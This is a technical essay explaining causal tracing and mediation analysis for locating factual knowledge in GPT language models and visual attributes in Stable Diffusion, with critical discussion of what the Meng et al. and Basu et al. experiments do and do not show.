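# Causal tracing of knowledge in generative models, and what it does not show about the other layers

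## Image generators, language models and what it means to locate knowledge in them

Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a given output. Researchers corrupt the network's input, restore the original activity of one layer at a time, and record whether the original output returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where language models recall facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied it to image generators in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023).

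Given the prompt "an apple in the style of Van Gogh", Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, produces an apple in thick, swirling strokes. The prompt supplies only the painter's name. The model learned how his paintings look during training, so that knowledge must be stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), whether in one layer or spread across all layers. Locating the knowledge means finding which part of the model holds it.

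If a single known layer holds a style, a copyrighted character or an outdated fact, a developer could change that layer and leave the rest alone. But "holds" can mean several things, so the question of which layer holds a piece of knowledge is ambiguous.

### How a language model completes a fact

Language models are the simpler case. A model of the GPT family cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Meng and colleagues write the work of one layer as a sum:

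$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, called its "hidden state". The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which gives each token a weighted mix of information from different positions. In a GPT model, the mix includes only the token's own position and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

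Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Both add to it, so the hidden state is a running total:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

A hidden state in a middle layer contains the contributions of that layer and every layer below it. Copying the state from one run into another copies all of those contributions at once, which makes it hard to attribute any effect to a single layer.

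Meng and colleagues use the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which "Seattle" should be the most probable next token. The model computes the probability of every possible next token only from the hidden state of the last token after the last layer. Because the last word, "downtown", isn't specific to Seattle, attention at some layer has to bring information over from the position of "Space Needle", and somewhere along the way a set of weights has to connect the tower's name to the city's. Causal tracing looks for where that happens by comparing three runs of the model: intact, damaged, and damaged with one state restored.

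### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. In training, the developers take an image, mix random noise into it, and adjust the network until it can estimate the noise. They rarely do this on pixels. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array, the latent, and according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) nearly all large image and video generators now work entirely in this compressed space. If $z_0$ is the latent of a real image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the network sees a mixture $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where the step number $t$ sets the proportions, and training minimises

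$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \right\|^2$$

with $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's estimate and $c$ for the encoded caption.

Drawing a new picture runs this backwards:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, $c$. In early Stable Diffusion this encoder is half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. It is itself a transformer, with 12 blocks that each hold an attention layer and an MLP.
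2. The program draws a random latent, which is pure noise.
3. The denoising network takes the latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and estimates the noise. A sampling rule removes some of it. The slightly cleaner latent goes back into the same network, and this repeats until the last step.
4. A decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) runs it 28 times per image. A GPT model needs one pass through its layers to name Seattle, but an image generator needs dozens of passes through its layers to produce the apple, so a claim about "the layer responsible for the style" doesn't specify which passes that layer affected the style in. A different random latent also gives a different apple, so a fair comparison between two versions of the model has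 to start both from the same noise.

There is one more ingredient. Left to itself, the network tends to follow the prompt only loosely, so at each step most systems run it twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference. The technique is classifier-free guidance. In the form Basu and colleagues give, with $w$ for the strength of the guidance, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + w \left( \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) \right)$$

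The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image. With $w = 0$, the formula gives the ordinary prompted estimate. With $w = 7$, the result is eight times as far from the unprompted estimate as the prompted estimate is. If a layer's effect appears only in the prompted half of the calculation, the formula multiplies that effect by the same factor, $1 + w$.

### UNets and diffusion transformers

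In the Stable Diffusion models that Basu and colleagues traced, the denoising network is a UNet. The latent shrinks as it passes through a series of "down" blocks, goes through a "mid" block at its smallest, and grows back to full size through the "up" blocks. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers of three types. Residual layers combine each location in the image with its neighbours. Self-attention layers let distant locations exchange information. Cross-attention layers connect the image to the prompt by giving each location a weighted mix of the encoded words. "Van Gogh" can influence the apple only through cross-attention, but the layers that turn it into brushstrokes could be any of the 70.

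Most leading text-to-image systems now use diffusion transformers instead of UNets, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of how design choices affect image generators. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the tokens through transformer layers much like those of a language model. The usual training method has also changed to flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to image instead of estimating the noise.

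*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical current system, in which a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) encodes the prompt, a diffusion transformer does the denoising, and an autoencoder converts to and from pixels. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes an open-weight model with much the same parts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose weights the company released in November 2026, is an exception. It produces an image token by token, as a language model produces text, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (凤凰网, 2026).

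Image generators no longer always take in the prompt through cross-attention, which matters for anyone trying to locate knowledge such as the style of Van Gogh. Zeng and colleagues sort current designs by how text enters the model. Some keep cross-attention. Others put the text and image tokens into one sequence and run attention over all of it, with either shared weights (single-stream) or separate weights for each type of token (dual-stream). Dual-stream did best in their own comparison, scoring 0.439 on a test of rendering long text, against 0.211 for cross-attention. In a dual-stream model such as FLUX, the text vectors change from layer to layer (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, 2025), so the layers do not all receive the same encoded prompt.

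Text encoders have also changed, from CLIP to the language model T5 and more recently to large language and vision-language models. The early tracing results therefore describe a kind of system that newer models now far outperform. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open-weight model, with a rating of 1035. Stable Diffusion XL was rated 677 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 was rated 548. Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked last of 165 models, with a rating of 455.

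### Facts and visual attributes

Meng and colleagues define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Each triple has one right answer, so they can measure the probability the model assigns to it.

A visual attribute is anything in an image that the prompt specifies. Basu and colleagues focus on objects, style, colour and action. They also wrote prompts for viewpoint and for the number of objects, but set these aside because the unedited model often got them wrong, leaving no correct output to trace. Zarei and colleagues use six categories: artistic styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. Both groups call all of these "knowledge", the word Meng and colleagues use for facts.

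"Knowledge" means rather different things in image generators and language models. In an image generator, an attribute such as style has no single right output. Countless images would count as an apple in the style of Van Gogh, so researchers need an automatic way to judge whether a given picture qualifies. They commonly use CLIP-Score, which passes the picture through CLIP's image network and the caption through its text network, then takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors, usually with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled. A higher score means a closer match, but how well it measures something like style is a separate problem.

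Attributes also differ in how much of the information the prompt contains. The Space Needle prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the model must supply it. A request for a red car already names the colour. The model had to learn what red looks like, but a layer that matters for redness in a particular image may do little more than pass on the information that the prompt said "red". Van Gogh's style is closer to the Seattle case, because his name doesn't describe the brushwork. If colours, styles and landmarks are all counted as "knowledge", a map of the important layers will mix layers that relay an instruction with layers that add what the instruction left out.

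### Storing, carrying and affecting

Which part of the model holds the style, then? Three different claims could be at stake.

A layer *stores* Van Gogh's style if its weights contain what the model learned about Van Gogh. This is a property of the trained model and doesn't depend on the prompt. A layer *carries* the style if its activations, the numbers it outputs during a particular run, contain information about Van Gogh, whichever weights that information came from. A layer *affects* the style if changing what the layer does changes whether the style appears in the picture.

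A layer can affect what a model generates without storing the relevant knowledge. Suppose a cross-attention layer copies the encoded name "Van Gogh" into the image, and later residual layers turn it into swirls. Removing the cross-attention layer may remove the swirls, even though the weights that produce the brushwork are in the later layers. Similarly, if a layer only keeps activations in a normal range, removing it would ruin Van Gogh's style along with everything else, but the layer doesn't store that style.

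Finding information in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about a finished picture from the denoising network's activations alone. As early as step 6 of 28, it answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model given the picture decoded at that step. Its accuracy stayed low when they withheld the activations or shuffled them between pictures, so the answers came from the activations. This is strong evidence that the activations carry the information, but it leaves open whether later layers use it. To test that, they ran a separate experiment in which they ranked components by their estimated contribution to an attribute, then intervened on the top-ranked ones to see whether the picture changed.

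Causal tracing works on activations. If restoring one activation in a damaged image generator brings a style back, that activation carried enough information for the rest of the network to produce the style. Saying that a layer stores the style is a further claim about its weights. Meng and colleagues use tracing to identify which modules take part in recalling a fact, and they test storage as a separate hypothesis by rewriting the weights of one MLP.

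Work on image generators often makes looser claims about where knowledge is located. Zarei and colleagues score each block of a diffusion transformer by how strongly the words of interest contribute to the image there. They describe the high-scoring blocks as the "dominant carrier" of knowledge, say it is "encoded" or "stored" there, and call the blocks "causally linked" to what appears. They check the ranking by giving the chosen blocks a prompt without the artist's name and seeing whether the style disappears. In PixArt-α, one of the models they studied, removing Picasso's style typically required changing the prompt in six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's required about 12. This is good evidence that those blocks together affect the style, and a fair indication of where the name influences the image. It is much weaker evidence about which weights contain the look of a Van Gogh,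 since a block can lose the style simply because it didn't receive the name.

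## How causal tracing finds a fact in a language model

Causal tracing is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Researchers studying gender bias brought the technique to language models, and Meng and colleagues then adapted it to study facts. The "total" and "indirect" effects they report also come from mediation analysis.

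### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease being treated. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin intake, which is the mediator.

Write $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Y$ for the patient's outcome and $Z$ for the amount of aspirin. Then $Z_x$ is the amount the patient takes when treated and $Z_{x^*}$ the amount the same patient takes when untreated. Pearl defines three quantities:

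- The total effect, $Y_x - Y_{x^*}$, is the outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it.
- The natural direct effect, $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}$, is the change when the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated.
- The natural indirect effect, $Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}$, is the change when the patient gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

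In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so its direct effect is zero. If we assume that aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the total effect is a full recovery, because the patient who gets the drug also takes aspirin. Neural networks are far from linear, so the direct and indirect effects inside them can also fail to add up to the total.

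Researchers can measure these effects in a neural network by running it on one input, running it again on another, and copying any internal value from one run into the other. Doctors can rarely measure them for one person, because they would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

### From gender bias to facts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, did this with GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". With "nurse", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

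The mediators they studied included single neurons, each of which is one number in a hidden state. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes when "man" is there instead. They measured its direct effect by putting "man" in the prompt and holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

The effects of single neurons summed to far less than their joint effect. In the small version of GPT-2, the indirect effects of all neurons, measured one at a time, summed to 4.0, while changing every neuron at once gave 112.3. In the largest version, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Changing a group of about 4% of the small model's neurons together matched the effect of changing them all. A neuron can therefore have little effect when tested alone and still belong to a group that has a large one. By contrast, the individual effects of attention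 heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) summed to within about 11% of their joint effect on a test of which person a pronoun refers to.

### The three runs

Meng and colleagues kept this design but replaced the swapped word with random noise and tested whole hidden states instead of single neurons. The procedure for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" is as follows.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the intact prompt. The program saves the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ for every token $i$ and layer $l$, and records the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". Call this $\mathbb{P}[o]$, where $o$ is the object of the fact.
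2. **Corrupted run.** The model starts on the same prompt. As soon as it has turned the tokens into vectors, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The model then continues as normal, usually towards a wrong answer. The probability of "Seattle" is now $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$.
3. **Restored run.** The model processes the noisy prompt again, but at one chosen token and layer the program overwrites the hidden state with the one it saved from the clean run. Everything computed afterwards can draw on that state. The probability of "Seattle" is $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$.

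Two subtractions then give the effects:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The noisy prompt corresponds to the untreated patient in the drug example, the intact prompt to the treatment, and the hidden state to the aspirin. The indirect effect is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when one hidden state is restored to its noise-free value while the subject stays noisy.

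Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for a very similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring a hidden state raised the probability to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which here would give 0.54. A result of 0 means that the restoration did not change the probability, and 1 means that it brought the probability back to its original value. The division makes it easier to compare a fact that the model predicts with near certainty to one that it predicts less strongly.

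Each restored run tests one hidden state. The prompt used by Hase and colleagues has nine tokens, because the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". GPT-2 XL, the main model in the original study, has 48 layers, so a nine-token prompt gives 432 states to test. The results form a grid of tokens by layers, and the researchers look for cells with a large indirect effect.

The method determines the results of some cells in advance, so only the others can be informative. Restoring the last token's state after the last layer always brings back the full original probability, because the model computes its answer from that state. Restoring the initial vector of a word outside the subject has no effect, because the noise did not change that vector.

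### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

Meng and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. To choose them, they had the model continue the openings of factual statements and kept the cases in which it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They repeated each trace with ten different samples of noise.

On average, the noise has a much smaller effect than in the Space Needle example. The correct answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the authors report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Almost a third of the original probability therefore remained. One likely reason is that the rest of the prompt still contains clues. In one of their examples, the word "performing" appears to be enough for the model to predict that a musician plays the piano.

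The largest indirect effects appeared in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is no surprise. The other was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the single state at layer 15 there raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points on average, or 47% of the total effect. (The paper's appendix gives the restored probability at this layer as 15.0%, which would make the effect only about 6.5 points. The same 15.0% appears in the appendix for the MLP experiment described below, where it fits, so it may be there by mistake.)

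It makes sense to find such an effect at the last subject token. Each position in a GPT model can only use information from itself and earlier positions, so "le" is the first place where the model can combine all the pieces of "The Space Needle". But the design did not guarantee that one vector in the middle of the sentence would be enough to recover much of the answer. By layer 15, the vector at "le" contains enough about the tower to do this, even while the vectors for the other subject tokens remain corrupted.

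The hidden state at layer 15 includes the outputs of earlier layers, so the 8.7 points can't be attributed to layer 15 alone. To find out which type of module was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single module's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time.

| What the experiment restored | Position | Average indirect effect, in percentage points |
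|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 |

MLPs account for much more of the effect than attention does at the subject, while attention matters more at the end of the prompt. According to the authors, the need to restore ten layers at once suggests that the decisive information builds up across layers, which makes it hard to identify any one MLP as the source of a fact.

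The averages also combine facts that behave differently. Choosing the most effective layer at the last subject token separately for each fact raised the average probability of the right answer to 19.5%, well above what any single fixed layer achieved. In some prompts the last subject token hardly mattered. GPT-2 XL relied on the first word, "Windows", to complete a sentence about who makes Windows Media Player. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it relied on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title and may not have had a stored fact about her. A trace shows which activations support the right answer, but not whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it.

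Meng and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in two smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the peak layers differed between models. In the two larger models, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token also had a visible effect, and the researchers acknowledge that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these models.

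They also compared their causal tracing maps with maps from integrated gradients, which scores each activation by how sensitive the output is to it. The integrated gradients maps were scattered, and neither the last subject token nor the middle MLPs stood out. The authors conclude that causal tracing is more informative. Its maps are cleaner, but a disagreement between two methods doesn't by itself establish which is right.

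### Freezing the later MLPs

Restoring a state in a low layer puts clean information about the subject back into the model and lets every later layer process it. An indirect effect doesn't distinguish between these two contributions. If restoring layer 5 brings back "Seattle", the layer 5 state may already contain the connection to Seattle, or it may only identify the tower, with later layers supplying the city.

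Meng and colleagues tested this by cutting the later MLPs out of the restored run. They first saved the outputs of the MLPs at the subject token from the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state as before, but forced the MLPs at that token to keep producing their saved, corrupted outputs, whatever the restored state would have led them to compute. If $m_{i*}^{(k)}$ is the corrupted output of the MLP in layer $k$, and $L$ is the number of layers, the token's final state becomes

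$$h_i^{(L)} = h_{i,\,\text{clean}}^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \left( a_i^{(k)} + m_{i*}^{(k)} \right)$$

The attention terms $a_i^{(k)}$ still respond to the restored state, but the MLP terms don't. The experiment measures what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that passes through chosen paths while the others are blocked. Here the chosen paths are those that avoid the MLPs at the subject token.

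With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that a low-layer state identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, which the middle MLPs must add. A state above those MLPs already includes what they contributed, so it no longer needs them. Freezing the attention modules in the same way produced no similar gap.

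This is the only experiment in the study's tracing work that tests what later layers add after the restored one. A low layer can have a sizeable indirect effect in the ordinary experiment even when nearly all of that effect depends on MLPs in higher layers. Anyone who looked only at the ordinary traces might therefore locate the fact too early in the network.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J with 501 facts to prepare for MEMIT, a method for changing many facts at once. Freezing the MLPs opened a large gap between the two sets of effects, and the gap shrank after layer 8. They therefore took the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 to be the most important for recall. Comparing the gap at different restored layers narrows down where the important MLPs are, but it doesn't measure each one's contribution, because the experiment freezes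 many of them together.

The frozen outputs are whatever the MLPs compute for a garbled name, and they may push the model towards a wrong answer. The lost effect could come partly from that interference and partly from the missing contribution of a working MLP, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The result for attention needs more caution. In GPT-J, restoring the attention outputs in the earliest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect, yet freezing attention at that token did not change the curve. In the mass-editing paper, Meng and colleagues suggest that early attention is involved in recognising the subject's name and doesn't mediate the recall of facts about it. They may well be right, but the freezing test could hardly have shown otherwise for a name of several tokens. When the program restores the state at "le" in "Space Needle", the states at "Space" and "Need"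 remain corrupted, so attention at "le" has mostly corrupted information to gather from them, whether or not it is frozen. The test is therefore weak evidence about how much attention contributes when the whole name is intact.

### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed an account of how a GPT model recalls a fact. When the model processes the last token of the subject, each MLP in the middle layers receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs a vector that encodes its properties. These outputs accumulate in the hidden state. Attention in the higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict the next word. For the Space Needle, the middle MLPs would add "Seattle" to the state at "le", and later attention would carry it to "downtown".

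Under the localized factual association hypothesis, a model recalls a fact in the MLPs of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject. This fits earlier research in which an MLP works like a lookup table. The MLP's first matrix responds to a pattern in the input, the "key", and its second matrix produces the associated content, the "value".

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others. The traces support the position and the range of layers well, at least on average. The ten-layer restorations and the frozen MLPs are both evidence for the role of the MLPs. The evidence for the copying step is that attention has large effects near the end of the prompt, as expected if attention brings the answer there. None of these experiments examines the content of the MLP outputs, so the claim that these outputs consist of memorised properties of the subject is an interpretation.

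The hypothesis is also less local than its name suggests. Meng and colleagues conjecture that no layer in the middle range has a special role and that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. They base this on an earlier finding that exchanging transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. On this view, the peak at layer 15 marks where restoring a single state helps most in a process shared across layers, and it doesn't mean that layer 15 holds the facts.

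More recent work suggests that this account doesn't apply to every language model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared factual recall in GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention modules in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than MLPs did. All of these models predict text one token at a time with the same broad type of network, so design differences within that type are enough to change which modules contribute most to recall. The 2022 result is best read as a finding about GPT-style models.

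### The direct effect

Mediation analysis offers a second measurement that Meng and colleagues mention only in a footnote. To find the direct effect for a hidden state, one would run the model on the intact prompt and replace that one state with its corrupted version:

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{P}_{\text{corrupted } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

If "Seattle" stayed highly probable, the rest of the network could produce the answer without a clean copy of that state. If the probability collapsed, the model would depend on the state. The indirect effect can't distinguish these cases, because it only measures how much of the answer's probability one clean state restores. A model with two independent routes to "Seattle" could have a large indirect effect on either route without needing both.

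The authors write in a footnote that they found the direct effect "noisy and uninformative", in agreement with earlier work on gender bias by Vig and colleagues. That earlier work did get usable figures for attention heads, however. When all heads were changed together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, and the two added up to roughly the total. This doesn't contradict the footnote, because heads are a different kind of component from hidden states. But a noisy measurement doesn't show that the effect is small, and setting it aside left open how much the rest of the network contributes to a fact when one state is missing.

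## How causal tracing was carried over to Stable Diffusion

If factual recall in a language model depends on a few middle layers, an image generator might store information about objects, styles, colours and actions in an equally small part of its network. Basu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023, tracing the UNet and the text encoder separately. They had to change the procedure used for GPT because an image generator does not produce a next-word probability to measure, and the UNet runs dozens of times for each image.

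### The three runs for an image

For the prompt "apple in the style of Van Gogh", the UNet trace works as follows.

1. **Clean run.** The model draws the picture from the intact prompt, using classifier-free guidance as usual. This run supplies the clean activations of every layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The program adds random noise to the vectors for the words that name the attribute, here "Van Gogh", and leaves the other words alone. (This noise goes into the prompt and is separate from the noise that the picture starts from.) The finished picture no longer follows the prompt.
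3. **Restored run.** The model draws from the corrupted prompt again, but at every denoising step the program overwrites the activations of one chosen layer with those from the clean model. The other layers run as normal.
4. **Scoring.** CLIP compares the finished picture with the original caption.

With $a_i$ for the restored layer, $x$ for a finished picture and $c$ for the original caption, the indirect effect is

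$$\text{IE}(a_i) = \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i), c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x^{\text{corr}}, c)$$

Basu and colleagues first defined this as an absolute value, which would have credited a layer for making the picture worse. The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2024 keeps the sign. In practice they leave out the second term, the corrupted picture's score. This doesn't change the order of the layers, since that score is the same whichever layer the program restores. They report only the restored picture's CLIP-Score and call a layer a causal state if the score passes a cut-off based on human ratings.

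These scores therefore mean something different from the 8.7 points that Meng and colleagues measured in GPT-2 XL, which were a gain in probability over the corrupted run. A restored picture's CLIP-Score includes whatever match the corrupted picture already had. For example, a picture of a plain apple still matches part of "apple in the style of Van Gogh".

The text encoder runs only once per picture, so the program intervenes once, at one layer and one token. The encoder then produces a partly repaired set of vectors, which the unmodified UNet uses at every step. This procedure is closer to the original method than the UNet trace is.

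| | GPT-2 XL | UNet | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that receive noise | The subject of a fact | The words naming the attribute | The words naming the attribute |
| What the program restores | One token's hidden state at one layer | A whole layer | One layer at one token |
| How often | Once | At every denoising step | Once, before denoising starts |
| What the researchers score | Probability of the right word | Match between picture and caption | Match between picture and caption |

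Restoring a whole UNet layer replaces its activations everywhere in the picture, so the trace can't show whether the apple or the background mattered more. Restoring it at every step also hides when the layer mattered, so a layer that fixes the composition early could get the same score as one that adds brushstrokes late.

### The captions and the layers

Basu and colleagues built their captions from templates. For objects, they combined 24 everyday things (the printed list includes "tv" twice) with seven locations, as in "a photo of a vase in the kitchen", for 168 captions. For style, they combined 80 objects with seven styles (Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Van Gogh, Leonardo, Michelangelo and baroque), for 560 captions. For colour, they combined 80 objects with seven colours, for another 560. For action, they combined 14 animals with eating, running, sitting and sprinting, for 56 captions.

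Restoring each of the UNet's 70 layers once for all 1,344 captions would require about 94,000 pictures, not counting repeats with different starting noise. Testing each denoising step separately would multiply that number by the number of steps, so one might restore a layer at all steps together instead.

The 70 layers include a type that the main text of the paper doesn't list. Besides self-attention, cross-attention and residual layers, the appendix includes feedforward layers, which do the same kind of work as the MLPs in a language model. Going by the layers' names, they divide up like this:

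| Part of the UNet | Self-attention | Cross-attention | Feedforward | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down blocks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| Mid block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Up blocks | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 39 |

The text encoder has 12 blocks, which contain 24 layers in all. Like a GPT model, it lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, but its developers didn't train it to predict the next word.

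### What the UNet traces showed

Causal states turned up in many parts of the UNet, and different attributes had different ones. Basu and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of layers:

| Attribute | Restoring this layer brought the attribute back | Restoring this layer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The first self-attention layer | The last cross-attention layer in the down blocks |
| Objects | A residual layer in the second down block | The first cross-attention layer |
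| Colour | A feedforward layer in the second down block | The feedforward layer in the mid block |
| Action | The cross-attention layer in the mid block | The last cross-attention layer in the down blocks |

These patterns don't always hold. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought the style back in most cases. The layer that failed for action did so mainly on running, sprinting and eating.

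The researchers also report that causal states are denser in the up blocks than in the down or mid blocks, but they don't give the number in each. The up blocks contain 39 of the 70 layers, so they would have the most causal states even if the proportion were the same throughout the UNet. The claim is harder to judge because all the examples in the table come from the down and mid blocks.

The differences between attributes are the more interesting result, since they suggest that no single group of layers handles everything in the prompt. But the captions differ in more than the attribute, because action captions are always about animals, while colour and style captions cover 80 kinds of object. Each attribute also has its own cut-off, so a layer could count as a causal state for one attribute and fall just short of the cut-off for another while doing much the same thing for both.

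### Cross-attention

The paper is inconsistent about cross-attention. In the introduction, Basu and colleagues say they were surprised to find that the cross-attention layers are not causally important, and that much of the knowledge is in residual and self-attention layers. In the results, however, they name the mid block's cross-attention layer as a causal state for action. Both statements also appear in the conference version. The introduction probably describes the general pattern, to which the mid-block layer is an exception.

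Even as a general pattern, the finding shows only that a single clean cross-attention layer is usually not enough. The UNet still needs cross-attention, because the prompt can reach the picture only through it. The UNet has 16 cross-attention layers. If the program restores one, the other 15 still receive a prompt in which noise has garbled "Van Gogh", and they may well outweigh the clean layer. So if the name entered the picture through many layers together, we would expect each layer to score low on its own.

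### Why a layer that hasn't seen the prompt can restore a style

The result for style looks strange given the order of the layers. The layer that restored Van Gogh's style is the self-attention layer in the UNet's first attention block, and self-attention comes before cross-attention in every block. At each denoising step, the UNet therefore computes this layer before any cross-attention layer processes the prompt. Its activations can depend only on the step number and the latent, which is the unfinished picture.

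If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same latent, as a fair comparison requires, the first self-attention layer's activations are identical in both runs at the first step, and restoring them changes nothing. By the second step, the latents differ because the cross-attention layers in the clean run have used "Van Gogh" once to shift the picture slightly towards his style. The first self-attention layer's activations now reflect that shift, so restoring them copies information about the clean picture in progress into the restored run.

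Basu and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from the list of layers in their appendix. We can also tell from it whether the clean activations come from the clean run's own latents or from running the clean model on the restored run's latents, which is unclear from their equations. If they came from the restored run's latents, restoring the first self-attention layer could never have any effect, because that layer doesn't receive the prompt and would get the same latent in both cases. Restoring it did have an effect, so the activations must come from the clean run's own latents.

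They describe this layer as storing knowledge about style. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the layer's activations carry the style once the rest of the network has started to generate it. The weights that map the painter's name to that style could be anywhere else in the UNet.

The same problem affects every other UNet layer to some degree. A layer after the first cross-attention layer responds to both the prompt and the latent, and the latent also contains the effects of the prompt from all earlier steps. Late in the process, the clean latent is close to a finished picture, so restoring a layer at every step repeatedly gives the network information about the picture it is supposed to reproduce. Yamamoto and colleagues found that activations can contain a lot of this information early on.

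In the GPT trace, the model goes through its layers once for each answer, so a restored state contains only what the layers below it computed from the prompt. In the UNet, a restored activation also contains the results of earlier passes through the entire network, including the layers above it.

### Replacing the whole caption with noise

In another experiment, Basu and colleagues corrupted the entire caption, not only the attribute. They restored the second residual layer of the second down block, a causal state for objects, and replaced the encoded caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The objects still appeared in the example pictures. When they restored randomly chosen non-causal layers instead, the pictures didn't recover.

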